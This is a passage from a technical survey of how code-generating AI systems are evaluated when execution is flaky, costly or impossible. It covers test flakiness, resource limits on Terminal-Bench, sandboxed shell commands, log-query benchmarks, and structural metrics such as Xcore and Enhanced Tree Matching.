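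The test therefore has to check a property of the output instead of its exact value. Checking that the winner is on the list is not enough, because a function that always returns the first name would pass. A better test draws 1,000 winners from five names and requires each name to come up between 150 and 250 times. This rejects a fair function less than once in a thousand evaluations, but it usually accepts one that gives the first name a 22% chance instead of 20%. A narrower range would catch more biased functions but also reject more fair ones.

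Test results can also vary when the code under test is not random. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, ran the tests of 116 popular projects ten times in each of nine combinations of operating system and Node.js version (Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser). In 65 projects, the outcome depended on the environment, such as the operating system or the browser. Five projects had tests that failed intermittently for other reasons. In one of them, the setup fails whenever the database takes more than ten seconds to clear.

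A project whose test results depend on the environment can still be predictable. For example, a test may fail every time on Windows and pass every time on Linux. An evaluator can prevent this variation by keeping the environment the same, but a slow database can still cause a failure on an otherwise identical machine.

Wang and colleagues ran each of their new SWE-bench tests 20 times to help identify those that fail intermittently. But a test that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Hashemi and colleagues built a tool that skips and reports tests in environments where they are known to fail, so that these failures do not block the project. In a benchmark, however, a skipped test cannot detect wrong code.

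Rerunning only the failures takes less compute, but it favours the code under test. Sullutrone and colleagues give each query three seconds, run it again if it exceeds the limit, and count the second outcome. They also require the reference query to finish within 1.5 seconds. If a correct query times out in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, one retry reduces false rejections to 1%. On a machine that stays busy, the second run will probably be slow too, so the benefit is smaller. Retries are riskier for unit tests, because a program with a real bug may fail only when two of its processes finish in a particular order, and each retry gives it another chance to pass.

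### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Limits on memory and processing power can also change scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated these amounts as hard limits and stopped any task that exceeded them, even for an instant, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

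Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, surrounding software and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

Only part of this gain came from preventing accidental crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources made the benchmark more reliable, but raising it further made the tasks easier. The first increase cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change by more than chance could explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. For example, in a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some language models begin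 by installing several large Python packages. Under a tight limit they run out of memory during the installation, while a language model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. It also appeared with other Anthropic models, but the company did not rigorously test models from other developers. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which a task is stopped. It recommends choosing the two levels so that their scores differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their settings.

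Terminal-Bench adopted this approach for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. This process produced the eight-hour time limit for every task. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments. Timeouts and errors became less common than in version 3.0, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes) on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit that does not affect today's models could affect a later one that works differently. With long time limits, agents also no longer score higher for working quickly.

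### Randomness in the model being tested

Because a language model's code differs between attempts, its score would vary even if every program behaved identically on every run. Let Y be 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and let C be the code that the model wrote. The variance of Y splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C]\big)}_{\text{different code}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)\big]}_{\text{same code, different result}}$$

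To measure how much results vary when the same code is rerun, an evaluator has to save the code and score it several times. Generating more samples, as pass@k requires, mixes this variation with the variation between samples. It can also hide a flaky test, because only one of the k samples has to pass.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much overall benchmark scores vary from run to run. They tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

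Half of the combinations used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. Their scores still varied, partly because the software that runs the models has the same floating-point effects as a parallel sum in a database. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, which may then change everything after it. The attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Each attempt produced a new patch, so these figures combine variation in the model with any flakiness in the tests, and they do not show how much each contributed.

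The remedy is to run the whole evaluation several times and report the average score. If each system's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the difference between two systems run once each has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. Averaging ten runs of each system would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points but take ten times as much computation.

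### SQL that calls a language model

All these remedies are harder to apply when the generated code itself calls a language model. Google's BigQuery and the academic database system ThalamusDB offer AI operators, which are SQL functions that ask a model a question about each row. Queries can use them to filter a table by the content of a text, an image or a recording.

Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Shift*, examined what this does to execution accuracy. One of their questions asks how many positive reviews a film has. In simplified form, the reference and the generated query are:

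```sql
-- reference: returns 9
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM reviews
WHERE film = 'taken_3'
  AND AI.IF('Determine if the following movie review is positive:', body)

-- generated: returns 11
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM reviews
WHERE film = 'taken_3'
  AND AI.IF('Is this review positive? Review:', body)
```

Both queries are reasonable translations of the question, and the 11 reviews counted by the generated query include all 9 counted by the reference. The model apparently classified two borderline reviews differently because of the wording. Execution accuracy marks the generated query as incorrect because the counts differ.

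Since the prompts differ, the example does not show how much either count would vary between runs of the same query. It also does not show which count is more accurate. If people read the two extra reviews and found them negative, the generated query would be the less accurate one, even though its SQL is sound.

A fixed seed would not solve the problem, because two valid prompts can still lead to different answers. A numerical tolerance wide enough to accept 11 when the reference count is 9 would also accept many wrong counts. Alrashed and colleagues at Google instead evaluate the database logic and the AI operation separately.

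1. A language model splits each query into two parts. In the database part, `TRUE` replaces the AI condition, so the example becomes a count of all the film's reviews. The other part contains the AI operation and the text it applies to.
2. The evaluator runs the full queries and both parts of each.
3. A language model receives the question, the database layout, the queries and all the results. It rates the similarity of the database logic, the AI operation and the whole query from 1 to 5, and a rating above 3 counts as correct.

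In the example, the database parts should return the same number, and the judge only has to decide whether the two prompts ask for the same thing.

They tested the method on queries a model had written for SemBench, a benchmark of questions about text, images and audio, after checking by hand which queries were correct. They compared it with LLM-SQL-Solver, which asks a language model whether two whole queries are equivalent. The table shows the most accurate variant of LLM-SQL-Solver, which also received the execution results.

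| Database system and measure | Execution accuracy | LLM-SQL-Solver with results | Split evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery: valid queries accepted | 36.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| BigQuery: flawed queries rejected | 90.9% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| BigQuery: overall accuracy | 52.8% | 83.3% | 97.2% |
| ThalamusDB: valid queries accepted | 25.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| ThalamusDB: flawed queries rejected | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
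| ThalamusDB: overall accuracy | 26.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Execution accuracy clearly did badly here, but the comparison between the other two methods is less certain because the samples are small. The percentages imply only about 36 queries on BigQuery (25 valid, 11 flawed) and 15 on ThalamusDB (12 valid, 3 flawed). On ThalamusDB, the split method therefore made one mistake and LLM-SQL-Solver made two. A 95% confidence interval for the split method's accuracy is roughly 86% to 99% on BigQuery and 70% to 99% on ThalamusDB.

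Alrashed and colleagues also proposed the method that came out best, and decided themselves which queries were valid. They used one Gemini model to write, split and judge the queries, at a temperature of 1.0 and with no fixed seed, so repeating the evaluation on the same queries could give a different verdict. A fairer test would use a larger set of queries, outside reviewers and several runs of the judge.

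The database part of a split query is not always deterministic either. One example from Alrashed and colleagues looks for cars with a puncture and scratched paint, and ends with `LIMIT 100` but no `ORDER BY`. When `TRUE` replaces the AI condition, the database part can return any 100 cars if more than 100 are available. Splitting may also be harder for complex queries, since Alrashed and colleagues attribute its success partly to the relative simplicity of the queries in SemBench.

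When a query returns a list of reviews instead of a count, an evaluator could measure how much the generated list overlaps with the reference list. In the example, the generated query finds all 9 reviews in the reference list plus 2 others, so 82% of its results match. This gives partial credit for a near match, but it still treats the reference model's classification of each review as the truth. Human labels would be a better standard, though a benchmark would need them for every text, image and recording that its questions cover.

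## Logs and live systems where code cannot be run for scoring

Measuring execution accuracy requires running the generated code, which can be impossible, unsafe or too expensive. A sandbox, such as the isolated environment used for HumanEval, removes only some of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Example | Does a sandbox remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expired data | The logs from last year's outage no longer exist | No, unless someone saved a copy |
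| Restricted access | The logs contain confidential customer data | No, unless the owner releases them or someone makes a realistic substitute |
| Side effects | A command deletes a user account | Yes, if the sandbox is similar enough to the real system |
| Cost | A query reads a terabyte of data | Only if the evaluator puts less data in it |

Several of these problems can apply at once. For example, logs from an old incident may have expired, and outside researchers might not have had access to them even before that.

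### Log queries during incidents at Microsoft

When one of Microsoft's cloud services fails, a monitoring program or an engineer opens a ticket. The engineer on call then searches the service's logs and measurements for the cause, using KQL (Kusto Query Language), Microsoft's language for querying such records. Engineers usually post their queries in the ticket's discussion. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *XPERT*, describe a system that uses a language model to suggest the first query for a new ticket. One of their example queries begins roughly like this:

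```kusto
VMNodeMeta
| where date > ago(1d) and date < now()
| where region == "west us"
```

Each line passes its rows to the next, so these three lines take a table called `VMNodeMeta` and keep the rows from the past day in one region.

Before designing Xpert, Jiang and colleagues studied 346,508 incident tickets from the 30 services with the most incidents, covering January 2021 to November 2022. They included only tickets with at least one KQL query and found 712,222 queries. More than half of the tickets had just one query, and most queries were under 63 tokens. The most popular 5% of tables accounted for 80.9% of the queries.

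Jiang and colleagues considered the scoring methods of Spider and HumanEval hard to apply to the queries in tickets, even short ones on a few popular tables, because tickets sometimes lack the query results, which may not be easy to reproduce. They don't report how often either problem occurs, so it is unclear how many of the queries an evaluator could have scored by running them.

The time filter in the example above is one likely difficulty because it depends on the date of the run, as the ages in Spider 2.0-Snow do. An evaluator could substitute the original dates, but this works only while the logs from those dates still exist. Researchers outside Microsoft cannot try this because the company considers the data highly confidential and has not released them.

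A fixed set of test queries would also become outdated quickly. Jiang and colleagues reduced each query to a template by replacing specific values, such as the region, with placeholders. In an average month, more than 60% of queries had templates that differed from those of previous months, even within the same service.

In a pilot on one service that lasted about a month, one version of Xpert could look up the queries that engineers had just written for other tickets, while another had only older examples. The version with recent examples produced exactly the engineer's query for 17.69% of tickets, compared with 11.14% for the other. Exact match is a strict measure, but the gap suggests that recent queries differed enough from older ones to affect performance.

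Jiang and colleagues scored the queries with Xcore, which examines their structure without running them. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, also evaluated KQL without running it. They used Microsoft's parser to check that each query had valid syntax and named columns that exist, then compared its parts with a reference. On 83 questions based on queries that security practitioners had written for their own use, 83% of the generated queries passed the column check. But the values they filtered for, such as IP addresses and file hashes, had an average overlap with the reference values of only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A query with the wrong IP address usually runs without an error and returns nothing, which an analyst could mistake for the absence of an attack. Running the query on logs that contain the attack would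 show that it fails to find it.

### Commands that change the system

Unlike a log query, which only reads data, a shell command can delete files or accounts. *NL2CMD* (2023), a study of translating English into commands for the Linux shell Bash, warns that running generated commands in large numbers can destroy critical files. It adds that a command may work on one machine but crash another because their directories and permissions differ.

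The organisers of a 2020 competition on the same task considered running the commands but scored their structure instead. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* that execution would have required a sandbox with reproducible results and a way to compare side effects. Even then, a wrong command could pass, because if a directory contains only text files, a command that deletes everything and one that deletes only text files both leave it empty.

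In *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2024) describe a sandbox of this kind that they built at IBM. They wanted to find a model that could repair faults in running software, and wrote 125 tests for Bash and PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. Each test uses a container, an isolated environment that the evaluator deletes afterwards.

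1. A script prepares the container. If the task is to remove a user, for example, the script first creates a dummy user.
2. The container runs the model's command, with a time limit.
3. The evaluator lists the files that the command added, changed or deleted, and crosses off the expected changes. Adding a user, for instance, changes several system files.
4. The command fails if any unexpected change remains, if an expected change is missing, or if it prints an unexpected error. The evaluator also checks the rest of the printed output.

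The isolation was necessary, since models occasionally proposed `userdel`, which removes a user, or `rm -fr`, which deletes whole directories without asking.

Running the commands exposed errors that are hard to notice by reading. One command for counting the lines in a group of files returned twice the right number because it added the counting tool's own total to the individual counts. But the evaluator rejected some commands that Vo and colleagues considered correct. One worked out the date 90 days from now but stored it in a variable instead of printing it. The tests contain less repair work than the paper's title suggests. Of the 50 tests that require multi-line scripts, 41 are mathematics problems and only 9 concern system administration.

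Code that sets up cloud infrastructure is also hard to run for scoring. Engineers describe servers, storage and networks in code, and the cloud provider creates them from that description. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) tests only the template the code produces, a list of the resources to create, because real deployment can be slow and resource-intensive. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) replaces Amazon's cloud with LocalStack, a program that imitates most of Amazon's cloud services on a local computer. This avoids network delays and Amazon's limits on how often a program can send requests.

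*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) deploys the code on Amazon's real cloud. In its example, a template with valid syntax names an outdated machine image, the stored system from which a new server starts. The template passes an automatic check of its text but fails when Amazon tries to create the server. An emulator would catch this error only if it had a current list of the images Amazon offers.

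### Queries that cost too much to run

Some queries are safe to run but take a lot of computing time. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, study text-to-SQL on systems that process very large datasets, often across many machines. They used TPC-H, a standard database benchmark whose data can be of almost any size. On the same cluster, one TPC-H query took 13.3 times as long on about a terabyte of data as on about 10 gigabytes.

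Scoring multiplies such costs because each system needs a separate run for every question and every repeat. At $1 per query, testing one system ten times on 500 questions would cost $5,000, not counting the cost of running the language model.

Eizaguirre and colleagues limit the expense by stopping their agent after it has run one query, so it cannot keep revising and rerunning its SQL. They also relax the comparison with the reference by giving partial credit to results with unnecessary columns, because dropping a column costs a user far less than rerunning the query. For example, a result with the two required columns and one extra earns two-thirds of the credit for correctness. A result with the wrong number of rows or a missing column gets no credit.

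They also estimate what it costs to obtain a valid answer by retrying until one succeeds. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, so the expected cost per valid query is

$$\mathrm{CVQ} = \frac{C}{p}$$

If each attempt costs $2, a valid query costs $2.50 on average with a system that succeeds 80% of the time and $4 with one that succeeds 50% of the time. The same difference in accuracy costs more on larger datasets because each attempt costs more.

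The formula assumes that the user notices every failure, although Eizaguirre and colleagues acknowledge that users may not notice a wrong number of rows. It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and never answers the other half correctly. Then p is 0.5, and the formula gives twice the cost of a single attempt, but a user who kept retrying a question from the second half would never get a valid answer.

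An evaluator who only wants to know whether a query is correct can often use a much smaller database. SpotIt found many errors with only a few rows per table. But a test on a small database gives little evidence of whether the query is practical on a terabyte of data. In the TPC-H experiment, the agent's steps took most of the time on small datasets, but the query became the bottleneck on large ones. A query with an unnecessary join might therefore seem fast in a test and be too slow in real use.

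### Scoring log queries on saved logs

Expired and confidential logs are a problem only if the evaluator needs those particular logs. In *Chatting with Logs*, Seshagiri, Balyan and colleagues (2024) tested generated queries in LogQL, the query language of the open-source log storage system Loki. They used public logs from OpenSSH (remote logins), OpenStack (cloud server management) and HDFS (file storage across many machines). They wrote 424 questions with reference queries, based on dashboards that Loki's users had shared.

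1. Convert the saved logs to Loki's format and extract labels from each line, such as the name of the application.
2. Move the timestamps to recent dates while keeping the lines in order. Many questions ask about a period such as the past 24 hours, and Loki counts back from the current time, so with the original dates these queries would find nothing.
3. Run the reference and the generated query on a local copy of Loki.
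4. If the answer is a number, require an exact match, after rounding decimals to two places. If the answer is a list of log lines, calculate precision and recall.

Precision P is the share of returned lines that belong in the reference result. Recall R is the share of the reference lines that the generated query returned. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

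Suppose someone asks for failed logins to the root account. The logs contain 20 failed logins, 8 of them to root, but the generated query does not specify the account.

```logql
# reference: returns 8 lines
{application="openssh"} |= "Failed password for root"

# generated: returns 20 lines
{application="openssh"} |= "Failed password"
```

The generated query returns 20 lines, including all 8 correct ones, so its precision is 8/20 = 0.40, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.57. Another query might return only 6 of the 8 correct lines and nothing else, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.86. Ordinary execution accuracy would give both queries zero. An engineer investigating a break-in might prefer the first query despite its lower F1 score, because extra lines are easy to skip and one of the two missing lines could be the attacker's. The score also depends on how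 the user phrases the question. If the user had asked for the number of failed logins, the first query would have returned 20 instead of 8 and received no credit.

Seshagiri and colleagues used this procedure to measure the effect of fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of the task). Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered 21% to 28% of the numerical questions correctly, depending on the application. After fine-tuning on half of the examples, it answered 74% to 82% correctly, and its F1 score for lists of log lines rose from 0.16–0.19 to 0.62–0.74. At least some log queries can therefore be scored by running them.

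This doesn't help with Microsoft's old tickets if nobody saved the logs. A company could start saving the relevant logs with each new ticket, but it would still have to keep the test questions up to date. Seshagiri and colleagues spent 500 hours, or about 70 minutes per question, creating and checking a dataset that covered three applications. Microsoft's study covered 30 services that rarely shared query templates. Evaluators would also have to update the saved logs, because a query for the past 24 hours soon misses lines dated yesterday unless the timestamps are shifted again before a later test.

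### Replayed attacks

Researchers can also stage incidents and record the logs. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from eight simulated cyberattacks on a fictional company with an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The logs fill 57 tables in a MySQL database, which an agent queries to answer questions about the attacks. The evaluator checks the agent's final answer and gives partial credit for intermediate findings, so the agent can investigate in any order. The agent can't harm a real company, and other researchers can repeat the test. But analysts usually search these logs in KQL and the agent writes SQL, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can write KQL.

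Wu and colleagues also changed the database's contents and tested GPT-4o on each version. A reward of 1 would mean it answered every question correctly.

| Logs in the database | Period around one attack | Full 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and security alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Security alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The agent did best with only the alerts, partly because Wu and colleagues had based the questions on them. Leaving out the raw logs therefore removed distractions but little that the agent needed. Leaving out the alerts made the task harder, as it would be in a real attack that the security software missed. The choice of tables affected the reward much more than the length of the period did, so a score on saved logs partly reflects which records the benchmark's designers chose to include.

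*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) re-enacts attacks on Amazon's cloud. It uses synthetic variations to turn 129 anonymised patterns from Amazon's incident records into 794 cases, so it contains no customer data. For each case, a program builds a realistic cloud environment and carries out the attack in the original order but in less time. A query that looks for a long gap between two steps could therefore behave differently on the replayed logs.

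The benchmark's main record of activity is CloudTrail, a log of requests to Amazon's services that doesn't cover what happens inside a server. Amazon's agent found 41.9% of the expected facts that were not already in the alert in cases of unauthorised access, but only 18.0% in cases where an attacker ran a malicious file. Begimher and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing server logs. However, their security engineers had already removed findings that would be unreasonable to expect from the available logs, so the agent itself may explain part of the difference.

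*APTInvestBench* (2026) is designed to separate these explanations. It tests agents on the same attack actions with different sets of logs, and checks whether the evidence was in the logs, whether the agent's queries returned it, and whether the final report cited it. An agent could not have found evidence that was never in the logs, but it is at fault if a query returned the evidence and the report left it out.

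*SecRespond* (2026) covers some of what cloud logs miss by giving the agent a snapshot of an attacked server. The agent must explain the attack and write a repair plan with commands. The ten scenarios were built on real cloud servers and chosen to resemble the mix of problems on 372 servers that attackers had broken into. Even if they match past incidents well, they may not include the next kind of attack.

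### Permissions and events that a copy lacks

A copy can also give the code more permissions than it would have in real use. In IBM's containers, the test user can run any command as an administrator without a password. If a model omits `sudo`, the prefix that requests administrator rights, the test adds it. This is reasonable for checking whether the model generates the right command, but the same command could fail on a company's server. A query that joins two log tables may also work for a test user who can read both and fail for an analyst who can read only one.

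Events missing from the saved logs cause false accepts, like the missing row in the salary example. If the logs contain no disk errors, a query that misspells the error message returns nothing, and so does the correct query. An evaluator can add a log line for a known error, but not for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

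## Scoring code by its structure without running it

A parser can split a query's text into tables, filters and other parts even when nobody can run the query. A structural score compares those parts with the parts of a reference query, which requires no logs, permissions or sandbox. Most structural scores also give partial credit, so a query with one wrong filter scores higher than one that has almost nothing in common with the reference.

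The parser usually builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents code as operations nested inside one another. For the KQL line `| where region == "west us"`, the tree contains a filter, the filter contains a comparison, and the comparison contains a column, an operator and a value. The tree leaves out spacing and line breaks, so they can't affect the score. The scorer can also ignore order where it makes no difference, as with two filters in a row.

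CodeBLEU (2020) was an early attempt to add structure to a text score. It averages four numbers: the ordinary BLEU score, a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to the language's keywords, the share of matching subtrees in the two syntax trees, and the share of matching links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it. Jiang and colleagues considered it a poor fit for KQL because it needs adapting to each new language's operators.

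CodeBERTScore compares code using a neural network instead of a syntax tree. The network turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding code, and the score measures how similar these numbers are for the two pieces of code. Seshagiri and colleagues trained a version on LogQL queries to supplement their execution tests. They interpret a score of 1 as functional equivalence, but similarity can't establish that. Changing one digit of an IP address in a query barely changes the score, even though the query then searches for a different computer.

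### How Xcore works

Jiang and colleagues designed Xcore for the queries in Microsoft's incident tickets. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1.

V is 1 if the query passes two validity checks and 0 otherwise, though a query that passes both can still fail when run. First, KQL's syntax checker looks for grammatical errors. The second check infers each column's type from how the query uses it. If one line compares `StartTime` with `ago(3d)`, the column must contain dates, so a later line can't search it for text. This check also tracks which columns exist at each step. `summarize` drops every column that it doesn't group by or calculate, so a later line that uses a dropped column is invalid.

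S measures how many components the two queries share. It is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Seshagiri and colleagues used the same score for log lines, but here it is applied to parts of the query instead of parts of the result.

O compares what the generated query and the reference query would return, as inferred from their code. It uses an F1 score for the output columns and a yes-or-no match for the data source and for the return type, such as a table or a chart. Jiang and colleagues added O because a query can closely resemble the reference and still leave out the column an engineer needs, such as the response delay. They don't specify how these three results combine into O.

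The final score is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{Xcore} = \alpha V + \beta S + \gamma O, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

Jiang and colleagues give all three parts equal weight.

Suppose an engineer wants a list of the machines in one region that failed in the past hour.

```kusto
// reference
VMNodeMeta
| where date > ago(1h)
| where region == "west us"
| where status == "failed"
| project nodeId

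// generated
VMNodeMeta
| where region == "west us"
| where status == "failed"
| project nodeId
```

If each line after the table name counts as one component, the reference has four and the generated query has three of them. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.75, so S = 2 × 0.75/1.75 = 0.857. The generated query is valid and returns the right column from the right table, so V and O are both 1, and Xcore is (1 + 0.857 + 1)/3 = 0.952. But the missing line is the time filter, so the query lists every machine in the region with a recorded failure, however old. The engineer then has to work out which failures belong to the current incident.

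The penalty is even smaller for longer queries. If the reference has n components and the generated query omits one without affecting V or O, then

$$\mathrm{Xcore} = 1 - \frac{1}{3(2n-1)}$$

With ten components, the score is 0.982. The missing filter may make the result just as wrong, but it is a smaller part of the code.

Equal weights also give any valid query a score of at least 0.33, even if it reads an unrelated table. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) puts much more weight on filters. Its base score includes up to 5 points for the filters and up to 5 for a verdict on the query's meaning, so a query with bad filters can lose half of the base score. The right weights depend on the application, and an evaluator would need examples of useful and useless queries to choose them well.

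### The evidence for Xcore

Jiang and colleagues compared Xcore with BLEU and METEOR, another text score from machine translation, on queries generated for 3,000 incidents. Queries that scored below 30 out of 100 on Xcore had BLEU and METEOR scores spread from 0 to 100.

One of these queries scored 75.67 on BLEU and 87.02 on METEOR, but only 3.54 on Xcore. It used `=` in a filter where KQL requires `==`, inverted several operations, and had the wrong source table and output columns, so Xcore was clearly the better measure in this case.

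One selected case doesn't show how often Xcore gives a bad query a high score or a good query a low one. The spread of scores only shows that the three measures disagree. Jiang and colleagues don't report having engineers rate the queries, and they report only Xcore and exact matches for their month-long pilot.

Some of their other results suggest that small differences in Xcore mean little. CodeT5+, a smaller model trained on past incidents, had an average Xcore of 60.75 on the test incidents, slightly above Xpert's 60.27 with GPT-3.5. But Xpert reproduced the engineer's query exactly for 24.44% of the incidents, about one and a half times CodeT5+'s 16.13%. Exact copies are the clearest successes in this data because nobody ran the queries.

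A large difference in Xcore can also be misleading. Xpert tries to repair invalid queries. With GPT-4, it repaired 91 of 161, and the average Xcore of all 161 rose from 11.19 to 35.93. Each repaired query gains 33.3 points just for becoming valid, which accounts for about 18.8 of the 24.7-point increase. The average BLEU score of the 161 fell slightly, from 30.52 to 27.88. Most of the improvement in Xcore therefore came from making queries valid rather than making them more like the engineer's.

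### Exact set match and Enhanced Tree Matching

Spider's exact set match also compares components, but it gives no partial credit, and it rejects many correct queries written in an unfamiliar style.

A structural comparison can also accept wrong queries, which a strict text comparison can't. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) found in *ETM* that Spider's scoring script ignores the conditions that link joined tables, the number after `LIMIT`, and most uses of `DISTINCT`. Published results for Spider usually come from a setting that also ignores values, so a query with `salary > 5000` would match one with `salary > 50000`.

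The script's parser is also too limited for newer benchmarks. For example, it can't handle a list of values after `IN` or more than one subquery. On BIRD, none of the five systems that Ascoli and colleagues tested scored above 9.1%, although three had an execution accuracy of 50% or more.

Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), their replacement, tries to remove harmless differences before comparing two queries.

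1. Parse both queries into syntax trees.
2. Remove differences in notation, such as capital letters, the order of the selected columns, and temporary names for tables.
3. Apply 26 rules that rewrite equivalent expressions in the same form.
4. Accept the generated query if the two trees are now identical.

ETM applies some rules only if the database's schema guarantees a condition. `COUNT(*)` counts all rows and `COUNT(id)` counts the rows in which `id` has a value, so ETM treats them as equivalent only if the schema forbids empty values in `id`. It matches "the first employee when sorted by salary from highest to lowest" with "every employee who has the highest salary" only if the schema rules out ties by requiring unique salaries.

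Ascoli and colleagues measured the errors of all three methods on the output of seven systems for Spider and five for BIRD. The table shows the range across systems.

| Benchmark and error | Execution accuracy | Exact set match | ETM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider: false accepts | 10.0–23.0% | 2.8–6.1% | 0–0.1% |
| Spider: false rejects | 0% | 3.2–17.5% | 0% |
| BIRD: false accepts | 11.1–17.9% | 1.1–1.7% | 0–0.3% |
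| BIRD: false rejects | 0% | 20.7–28.9% | 0.8–2.7% |

ETM is much better than exact set match here, but the figures probably make it look better than it is, because Ascoli and colleagues wrote the rules after studying the errors of exact set match on these two benchmarks. A new model might write SQL in a way that none of the rules cover, and ETM would then reject more of that model's correct queries.

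In these figures, a query also counts as correct only if the schema guarantees that it is equivalent to the reference. A query that relies on a fact the schema doesn't enforce counts as wrong, even if that fact holds in every real database. This raises the false-accept rate for execution accuracy, much as unrealistic test databases do. Its 0% false-reject rate leaves out correct queries that fail because the reference is wrong. ETM would reject those queries too, because it uses the same references.

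The choice of scoring method affects some systems far more than others. C3, which prompts a GPT model without giving it examples, scored 79.5% on Spider for execution accuracy, 43.9% for exact set match and 58.5% for ETM. The rule about `COUNT` helped C3 more than any other, because GPT models often write `COUNT(id)` where the reference has `COUNT(*)`. SuperSQL led on execution accuracy, with 85.3% to CodeS's 83.0%, but CodeS led on ETM, with 73.2% to SuperSQL's 70.4%.

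### Separate scores for the parts of a KQL query

A single score may not show what kind of error a model makes. In *NL2KQL*, Tang, Abdi and colleagues (2024) report five separate structural scores for a Microsoft system that translates questions into KQL.

- The syntax score is 1 if the query follows KQL's grammar and 0 otherwise.
- The semantic score is 1 if the query is valid for the database's schema and 0 otherwise.
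- The table score is 0 if the query leaves out a table that the reference uses. Otherwise it is the share of the query's tables that also appear in the reference.
- The filter column score compares the sets of columns that the two queries filter on.
- The filter literal score compares the sets of values in those filters, such as dates and IP addresses.

The two filter scores use Jaccard similarity, the number of items that both sets contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

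$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Muzammil and colleagues give an example from a search for phishing emails. The reference query filters on the time, the threat type and the email policy, while the generated query leaves out the policy. Both read the same table, so the table score is 1, but the filter column score is 2/3.

"Semantic" is a misleading name for the second score, because a query can be valid for the schema and still answer a different question. Muzammil and colleagues therefore also call it schema validity. Tang and colleagues were able to run their queries and compare the structural scores with actual results. They used questions that security analysts wrote for two Microsoft databases.

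| Measure | Average for NL2KQL |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.988 |
| Schema validity | 0.960 |
| Tables | 0.822 |
| Filter columns | 0.699 |
| Filter literals | 0.666 |
| Overlap of returned rows | 0.534 |

Almost all the queries were valid, but on average the rows they returned overlapped with the reference rows by only about half. Tang and colleagues considered the execution results, averaged over rows and columns, the best indicator of performance. They also warned that the structural scores can be too low, because each question has only one reference and several queries may be equally good.

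The scores can also move in opposite directions. When Tang and colleagues removed the example queries from the model's prompt, the table score rose from 0.822 to 0.841, but the overlap of returned rows fell from 0.534 to 0.499.

Muzammil and colleagues found a much larger conflict between scores in their work on threat hunting. When they gave GPT-5 extra help, including the names of relevant tables and columns, schema validity rose from 0.700 to 0.861, but the table score fell from 0.700 to 0.283 and the filter column score from 0.404 to 0.114. They suggest this is partly because the references are brief, so a model loses marks for adding a correct filter that wasn't requested. The scores alone can't show how many of GPT-5's answers got worse and how many were just more elaborate.

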